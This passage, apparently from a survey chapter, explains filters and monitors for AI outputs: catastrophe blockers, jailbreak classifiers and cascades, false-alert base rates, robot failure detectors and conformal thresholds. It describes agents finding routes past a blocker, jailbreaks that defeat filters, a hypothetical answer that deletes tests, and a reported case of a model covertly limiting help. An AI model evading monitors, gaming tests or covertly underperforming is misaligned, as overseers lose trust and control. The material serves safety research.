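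Another group of agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions after the human phase, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty, and the probability of the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A filter that stays in place blocks the move even when the agent forgets to avoid it. The Pong Blocker also worked perfectly on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

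However, the agents kept learning while the Blocker was in place, so the separation was incomplete. In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way of dying that an early version of the Blocker missed, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

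The scheme also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The more rarely a generator does harm, the more it costs to gather examples of harm by watching it.

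Later work in robotics uses a learned system for more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to step in, which corrective action to take and when to return control, and a person can take over as a last resort. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning alongside the policy.

### Filtering injuries out of stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter on a text generator that did not learn from the filter's decisions. The generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier about a ninth of the generator's size estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character, and the system generated another sentence whenever the estimate was too high. The researchers treated any injury that got past the filter as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

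The researchers first trained the classifier on stories that people had labelled. Contractors then tried to fool it by writing passages that described injuries but that it would score as safe, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested word changes. GPT-3 paraphrased some of the successful passages to produce more. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier, but left the generator unchanged.

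The final classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. On about 100,000 new passages, it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. Yet when people compared filtered with unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

Wrongly rejecting a sentence does little harm here because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. The classifiers rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, so the system had to generate a little over two sentences for each one it released. A medical question, however, may have only one correct answer, and a filter that rejected a quarter of correct answers would make the system useless to many people. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict thresholds and leave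 open whether other tasks would allow such thresholds.

Random testing couldn't show whether the extra training had helped, since all four versions of the classifier missed only two or three injuries. But when contractors went looking for mistakes, the extra training at least doubled the time they needed to find one, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. So a filter's low miss rate on ordinary outputs does not show how well it withstands people trying to get past it.

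### Constitutional Classifiers

At the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a filter to stop people from extracting detailed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Instead of waiting for harmful examples to occur, they generated them from written rules:

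1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on one side, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the other.
2. A language model without training in harmlessness writes questions across all these categories, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and reword the examples, and also produce attempts to get round the safeguards.
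4. Two smaller or equally large models train on this data, together with ordinary harmless conversations. One becomes a classifier for inputs and the other a classifier for outputs.

The developers change what the filter forbids by editing the rules and generating new data. The list of permitted content helps the classifiers learn where the boundary lies and keeps them from blocking everything on a sensitive topic.

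The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect to read an answer while the model is still writing it (streaming). After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Its training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_k),$$

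where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens, and BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The first term keeps the model predicting text, which stabilises what it has learned.

The system can't resume an answer once it has stopped it, so only the highest estimate so far matters. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops at the second token, and the third estimate has no effect. Training therefore shifts gradually from using each token's own estimate to using the running maximum. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would contribute to learning.

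The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on one set of multi-turn conversations, with limits of 5% on two other sets.

The 2025 results come from two different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of them submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

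The second version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% without classifiers to below 5%. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. However, people did not spend thousands of hours attacking this version, so the 2025 experiments tested resistance to determined attackers on one system and practicality on another.

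### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

An extra refusal rate of 0.38% sounds small, but whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how rare harm is. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the others. It then gives

$$0.95\times100 = 95 \text{ true alerts} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.005\times999{,}900 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ false ones}.$$

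In ordinary use, only 1.9% of the classifier's alerts are real. On a test set where a tenth of the outputs are harmful, more than 95% of its alerts would be real, so such a test is a poor guide to how far to trust an alert in practice.

Catching more of the harmful outputs barely changes this. A classifier that caught all 100 with the same false-alarm rate would still be right in only 2% of its alerts. Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would leave about 500 false alerts and raise the share of correct alerts to 16%.

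An automatic filter that raises 5,000 false alerts blocks 5,000 answers, or one in 200. If a monitor sends that many alerts to people instead, reading them takes about 85 hours at one minute each. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Anthropic, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would produce about 10,000 false alerts per million harmless conversations, but each assessment includes a priority score that helps with human review.

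A cascade uses two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every output. It passes suspicious outputs to the second, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most negative examples.

Suppose a preliminary classifier uses a hundredth as much compute per output as the classifier in the first calculation. It flags 99 of the 100 harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones, and passes those on to the original classifier.

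| | Expensive classifier alone | Cascade, independent errors | Cascade, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked by the expensive classifier | 1,000,000 | 50,094 | 50,094 |
| Harmful outputs caught | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9% | 27% | 1.9% |
| Total cost | 100% | 6% | 6% |

Both cascades save the same amount of compute, but how much false alerts fall depends on how the classifiers' errors are related. If the errors are independent, the second classifier clears most of the first one's false alerts. If the classifier that uses less compute flags every harmless output that the other one flags, all 5,000 false alerts remain. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere in between, which is a reason to combine ones that work in different ways.

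### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applies this idea. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked. This change alone raised the amount of computation the filter needed by half.

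They then put a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute, in front of it. This first stage escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Relative to running the larger classifier on everything, the first stage used 0.33 of the compute and the second used 0.10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The obvious next step was to reduce the first stage's compute.

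The final system uses a linear probe for this. The protected model computes internal activations for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe's training labels describe only the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly predicts harm, so that it can score the beginning as harmless in both cases. During training they also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't trigger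 an alarm.

Unlike an origin discriminator, a harm classifier can use the generator's activations, because developers can run both harmful and harmless exchanges through the same model. But a probe trained on those activations depends on the model's internal workings, so developers may have to retrain it if they retrain the generator. The filter then loses some of the independence that makes it attractive.

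When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

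Cunningham and colleagues compare the four stages of development. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
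| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and separate classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, although part of the cascade's reduction came from newer models and better engineering. The evidence for greater protection is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain much of the difference. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the reward programme had found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

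How much false refusals improved depends on the baseline. The final system's rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

Other developers have built similar filters. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI whose first stage identifies the topic, such as biology, instead of looking for jailbreak attempts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open-weight guard model (a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs). It also learns from written constitutions, but covers many kinds of harm besides weapons. It uses 29 files of harmful content and 17 of harmless content, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

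Each HaloGuard constitution lists legitimate uses close to the forbidden ones, and its subcategories link to harmless content that a classifier could confuse with them. The files on violence also require examples of figurative language, so that the model can learn to allow phrases like "this homework is killing me". Anthropic keeps some details of its method secret for security reasons. With open weights, anyone can run and examine the filter, including people who want to get past it.

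### Filters on frontier models

By 2026, filters of this kind were being used to choose which model answered a user. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. False alarms do less harm with rerouting than with blocking, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also gave vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed.

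Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 initially limited its help with AI research without telling users, and that Anthropic reversed this policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Requests for this help now go openly to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

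Anthropic deliberately set the thresholds so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, which means the filters also catch requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that many successful jailbreaks reach only material inside it. But soon after the launch, even the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

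Developers can change a filter quickly and separately from the model, as Anthropic did over the following months. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the biology rules with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, and reroutings for biology fell by about 85% in its tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

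Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, for the next model, the cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often per session in its coding product. Part of the fall comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cybersecurity, and its filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. A more capable generator can therefore make a filter more disruptive for users even as the classifier improves.

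If the filter is kept out of training, training doesn't reward the generator for fooling it, but people still have a reason to try. In general, a filter much weaker than the generator can't reliably catch everything harmful, because the generator may be able to produce outputs the filter can't interpret. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks. Outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5 before its launch, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

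A filter that judges each exchange separately is also less effective against repeated attempts. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts will more likely than not succeed. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. At Fable 5's launch, it required 30 days of data retention, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

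## Detecting behaviour unlike the demonstrations

A harm classifier needs examples of what to forbid, but often nobody can list the harms in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy for placing a square nut on a peg. In different runs it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. Collecting examples of every failure is slow and sometimes impossible, and a classifier trained only on known failures may miss a new one. Developers usually do have records of the task going well. A monitor can learn from these what good behaviour looks like and raise an alarm when the AI does something different.

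### Measuring how unusual an output is

An origin discriminator already measures how unlike the demonstrations an output is. Since $D/(1-D)$ estimates the density ratio between expert and model, a low value of $\log D/(1-D)$ marks an output as unlike the expert's. If the discriminator is a neural network, its last layer produces a number $z$, which it converts to a probability with $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Solving for $z$ gives $\log D/(1-D)$, so a monitor can read the estimated log-ratio directly from the last layer and raise an alarm when it is too low. This estimate assumes equal numbers of expert and model outputs in training. With nine model outputs for every demonstration, $z$ is lower by $\ln 9\approx2.2$ for every output, and the developer has to add that back.

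This measure is weak because it compares the expert with only one generator. Suppose a later version of the model starts to give a fourth answer, d, besides the insecure program a, the sound program b and the better solution c. Answer d deletes the tests instead of fixing the program. Neither the expert nor the old model ever gave d, so the ratio is 0/0 and nothing in training determined the discriminator's score for it. If the old model's bad answers were all long, the discriminator may have learned to penalise length, in which case a short d would pass. Retraining on the new model's outputs would help only once d appears among them.

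One could avoid the comparison by replacing the generator with a uniform distribution over all possible outputs. The ratio would then rank outputs by $p_{\text{expert}}$ alone. In practice, this means training a generative model on the good examples and flagging outputs to which it assigns low probability.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using a generative model's likelihood to detect unfamiliar data can fail badly. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer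 bits per image, although they were unlike anything in the training data. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data is "simpler" than the training data.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the most probable outputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and most sequences contain around 90 heads. An alarm for improbable sequences would never go off for 100 heads. They proposed checking whether an input's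 likelihood is typical, so that unusually high values are suspicious as well as unusually low ones. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system learns the distribution of acceptable prompts and flags any that deviate strongly from it. After training only on safe English text, the system worked in more than 14 languages, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. However, it screens users' prompts rather than the AI's behaviour.

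The choice of safe examples matters in such systems. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes mathematics and coding problems among its safe examples, but adds harmless examples from the benchmarks that supply the unsafe ones. Without these additions, a detector could do well just by distinguishing abusive text from mathematics.

### Imitators that ask for help

When an alarm goes off, the system can hand control to the expert. DAgger's constant questions soon exhaust a human expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which asks only when a classifier predicts that the learner is about to deviate from the expert. They tested it on a simulated car:

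1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recordings by behavioural cloning. The classifier trains on situations where the developers know both the expert's steering angle and the learner's. It learns to predict whether the squared difference exceeds 0.0025, as it did in about 22% of the initial examples.
2. The learner drives. Whenever the classifier predicts a large difference, the expert takes over.
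3. The system keeps only the situations that the classifier flagged, and the expert supplies the right action for each.
4. The learner and the classifier both retrain with the new data, and the process returns to step 2.

With the classifier in place, even the learner from step 1 drove perfectly, and the expert was in control 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the learner drove perfectly on its own. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's exact state, so the experiment did not test whether a person could take over driving immediately.

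Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that deviation from the expert is a poor measure of danger. A robot gripper can safely take a different path through empty space, but a slight error can ruin a grasp. They measure novelty and risk instead. For novelty, they train several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and measure how much the policies' actions disagree. For risk, they train a network to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task, with a discount for later success, and subtract this estimate from 1. The novelty measure needs only demonstrations, but the risk measure also needs a signal for task completion.

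The control loop is as follows:

1. A person sets a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of steps. The system sets the novelty and risk limits at the 99th percentile of the values in situations that the robot has already visited.
2. At each step the robot calculates both values. If either exceeds its limit, the person takes over. Otherwise the robot acts.
3. While the person is in control, the system compares each of the person's actions with what the robot would have done. The robot resumes only when the difference is below its usual average and the risk is below its median.
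4. After each attempt at the task, the policy retrains on the person's actions and the risk network retrains on everything.

The stricter limit for resuming keeps control from switching back and forth. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Robots trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24, and those trained by a person who watched constantly and chose when to step in succeeded in 57. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. When the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

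During training, ThriftyDAgger required more actions from the person than SafeDAgger (about 44 per successful attempt, compared with 20) but interrupted them less often. When ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22.1 times and the robots completed 3.0 tasks.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

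Recent detectors monitor robot policies that plan several actions at a time. One of them, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. Xu and colleagues, who developed it, compared nine ways of scoring a situation. The best, logpZO, trains a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is its squared distance from the centre. Among the baselines, STAC samples 256 plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the plans from the step before, while PCA-kmeans measures the distance to clusters of training observations.

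Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also use only successes. Their detector, FIPER, combines two scores:

- For unfamiliar observations, one network learns to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on successful runs. The copy is poor on observations unlike those in training, and the size of the error is the score.
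- For indecision, the policy generates many plans for the same moment. Wide variation is not a problem in itself, since a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, so the score measures entropy, which is low when the plans form a few tight groups.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high. It caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. When one high score was enough to raise an alarm, it caught all the failures but wrongly flagged 95% of successes.

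Other detectors need examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. A small network reads the model's internal activations and learns from both successful and failed runs. The stated reason for using failures is that such models constantly meet new tasks, which a detector should not automatically treat as failures. The detector was tested on tasks left out of its training. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, extend this detector with runs in deliberately altered conditions.

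| Detector | Needs failures? | Result against baselines |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, from Xu and colleagues | No | logpZO in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation (STAC 9, PCA-kmeans 3) |
| FIPER, from Römer and colleagues | No | Balanced accuracy 78% (logpZO 69%, STAC 68%) |
| The detector in *SAFE* | Yes | AUC 78% on new tasks in simulation (best baseline 74%, logpZO 71%) |
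| SAFECAST, from Rajaprakash and colleagues | Yes | AUC 0.67 on a real robot running one of two models (SAFE 0.55) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. AUC is normally the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate it from a limited set of thresholds, which gives a detector that always predicts failure a score of 0, so their figures are not comparable with those in *SAFE*. On the robot's other model, always predicting failure beat SAFECAST on F1 (0.73 against 0.54), a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

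Combining signals also seems to help in methods other than FIPER. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far a robot's activations are from familiar ones and checks whether its successive actions are consistent, and finds that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The distance score tends to catch more failures than the consistency check when a robot keeps retrying the same movement, since its actions may then look consistent. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), which estimates the policy's uncertainty, reaches 79% accuracy on nine simulated tasks under FIPER's test procedure.

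All these accuracy figures need some caution because test runs often stop as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas failed runs continue to the time limit (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *EgoOddball*). A detector can therefore score well by flagging runs that last a long time. *EgoOddball* replaced FIPER's scores with a clock that used no sensor data, and the clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. The clock reached 97% and FIPER 71% on one of these tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place. In 816 new simulated runs of another policy, just ending each run at success raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

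The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, so FIPER's alarms reflect more than elapsed time, but the additional signal is modest. Among runs still going after a quarter of the time limit, where a clock does no better than chance, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data.

### Conformal thresholds

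Each of these detectors needs a threshold, and without failures to learn from, developers have to set it from successes alone. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a developer has 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs:

1. Record the highest score in each run. An alarm can go off at any step, so only the highest score matters.
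2. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. Use the value at rank $(99+1)\times0.95 = 95$ as the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the probability of exceeding it is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each task from the highest scores in this way, but at the 90% level.

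The guarantee is weaker with fewer runs. Römer and colleagues had ten for each real-robot task, so even a threshold set at the highest observed value would allow false alarms in up to one run in 11, or 9%. Without the added 1 in the formula, the threshold for 20 runs would be the ordinary 95% quantile, the 19th-lowest value, which allows false alarms in up to two runs out of 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction and treats its error level as approximate.

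A constant threshold can be too loose at stages of a task where scores are normally low, so Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over time. They average the scores at each step over some of the calibration runs, then use the rest to set a margin above that average. They choose the margin so that 95% of successful runs stay under the resulting threshold at every step, which keeps the guarantee for the whole run. The threshold that worked best for FIPER lacks this guarantee because it uses a separate quantile for each step. If a successful run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

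Even a valid guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that raised alarms at random in 5% of runs would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. The guarantee also requires calibration runs and new runs to come from the same distribution, an assumption that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states for STAC. New objects, different lighting, a reworded instruction or a retrained policy can violate this assumption.

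How much this matters in practice varies. When Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera by 10 cm in the middle of a run, the old thresholds still worked well. On real robots, they tried a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a towel of a new colour. With the old thresholds, some detectors flagged almost every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so perhaps the alarms were justified.

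Rajaprakash and colleagues instead prepare for changes by adding clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the calibration runs. This improved detection in most of their tests, but it does not restore the guarantee, because the real changes may differ from the ones they tried.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

A detector of this kind responds to differences from the demonstrations, and a difference can be good or bad. The programs from before show the four possibilities:

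| | Like the demonstrations | Unlike the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The sound program b: no alarm | The better solution c: false alarm |
| Bad | The insecure program a: no alarm | Deleting the tests, d: alarm, if the detector recognises it as new |

Römer and colleagues sorted robot runs in a similar way, by whether the robot succeeded and whether the setting was familiar. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures in familiar settings than for successes in unfamiliar ones, as they should be. But a robot that drops an object in a familiar setting soon sees something that never happens in successful runs. The insecure program is harder to detect because the expert writes it 70% of the time, so nothing about it is unusual. Any threshold that accepts the expert's normal work would also accept this program.

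Catching it requires information about outcomes, which the demonstrations don't contain. ThriftyDAgger gets this information from its task-completion signal, so it can ask for help at a familiar but delicate step, such as placing the ring over the peg. *SAFE* gets it from failed runs, and for a program it could come from a security test. The better solution c instead needs a reviewer, who can approve it when the alarm flags it. A system that automatically blocks everything unusual would discard it.

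## Does a discriminator teach more than copying the demonstrations does?

Developers can also use demonstrations to train the generator, either by behavioural cloning or by rewarding it for outputs that a discriminator classifies as the expert's. Both methods aim to match the expert's distribution. The second needs far more computation, because the generator must write new answers throughout training and a discriminator must score them. Since 2025 several teams have reported large gains from the second method, although in theory it should often do no better than cloning on language models.

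### Why the two routes should agree

In *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (2022), Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai asked why GANs had succeeded with images but not with text. They argued that making a model's text harder to distinguish from the expert's indirectly raises the likelihood the model assigns to the expert's text, and that a language model can be trained to raise this likelihood directly.

Let $f(x)$, between 0 and 1, be a discriminator's estimate that the model wrote $x$. Its advantage is

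$$\alpha(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f(x)],$$

which is 1 for a perfect discriminator and 0 for one that guesses. The simplest case is a model whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, $\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(x) - \log Z$. Differentiating the KL divergence that cloning minimises gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[f_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f_i] = \alpha(f_i).$$

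So cloning stops exactly when none of the features distinguishes the model from the expert. If the features are word counts, a discriminator might detect that the model writes "the" too rarely, and training would make the word more frequent until the counts match. Setting the model's word frequencies directly from counts of the expert's text gives the same model immediately.

For other models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that any discriminator with an advantage of at least $a$ can be used to lower the model's log-loss, its average negative log-probability on the demonstrations, by at least $a^2/2$. The new model makes suspicious outputs less probable:

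$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z}.$$

This changes the log-loss by $a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f] + \log Z$. Since $e^{-u}\le 1-u+u^2/2$ for $u \ge 0$ and $\log(1+v)\le v$, the second term is at most $-a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[f] + a^2/2$. The total change is therefore at most $-a\,\alpha(f) + a^2/2$, which is at most $-a^2/2$.

In the three-answer example, a discriminator that flags only c has an advantage of 0.2, because the model gives c 20% of the time and the expert never does. Multiplying the probability of c by $e^{-0.2}$ and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the log-loss from 0.846 to 0.809. This drop of 0.037 is larger than the guaranteed 0.02.

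Conversely, if one model has a lower log-loss than another, the ratio of their probabilities gives a discriminator that can distinguish the worse model's outputs from the expert's.

For long texts, computing $Z$ would require summing over every possible text, so the method works on one token at a time. In each round, it finds a discriminator for the next token and uses it to reweight the model, until the discriminator's advantage falls below a chosen $\epsilon$. With an initial log-loss of 3 nats per token and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this takes at most 600 rounds.

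The argument assumes that the model can incorporate whatever the discriminator has learned. Suppose a model of people's ages can only spread its probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. Maximising likelihood sets that maximum at the age of the oldest person alive, 119 at the time, since a lower one would give that person a probability of zero. Under this model, one person in six is at least 100, which is easy to recognise as false. A lower maximum would make the model harder to distinguish from the real population, so in this case maximising likelihood conflicts with making the model hard to distinguish. For neural networks, adding the discriminator to the model produces a larger network with a lower log-loss, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that one might simply train a larger model from the start.

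Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask a similar question about reward models. Developers could fit a generator directly to people's judgements, but they usually fit a reward model first and then use it to train the generator by reinforcement learning. The reward model can't contain more information about the judgements than its training data does, and the generator's own samples add none.

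Take pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. On the direct route, the generator's own log-probability serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, and training produces a generator $\hat\pi$. On the two-stage route, a separate reward model minimises the same loss, and reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward plus the entropy $H$. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the functions $\log \pi$ that the generator can, and that both stages reach their optimum. The fitted reward is then $\log\hat\pi$, and reinforcement learning maximises

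$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \hat\pi(y)] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The second stage only recovers the generator that the direct route had already found. With a KL penalty towards a reference model, the result still holds if the generator can represent the best policy.

A related result applies to demonstrations. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the expert's answers and lowers that of the generator's own answers. On average the second part does nothing, because the generator's probabilities always sum to 1:

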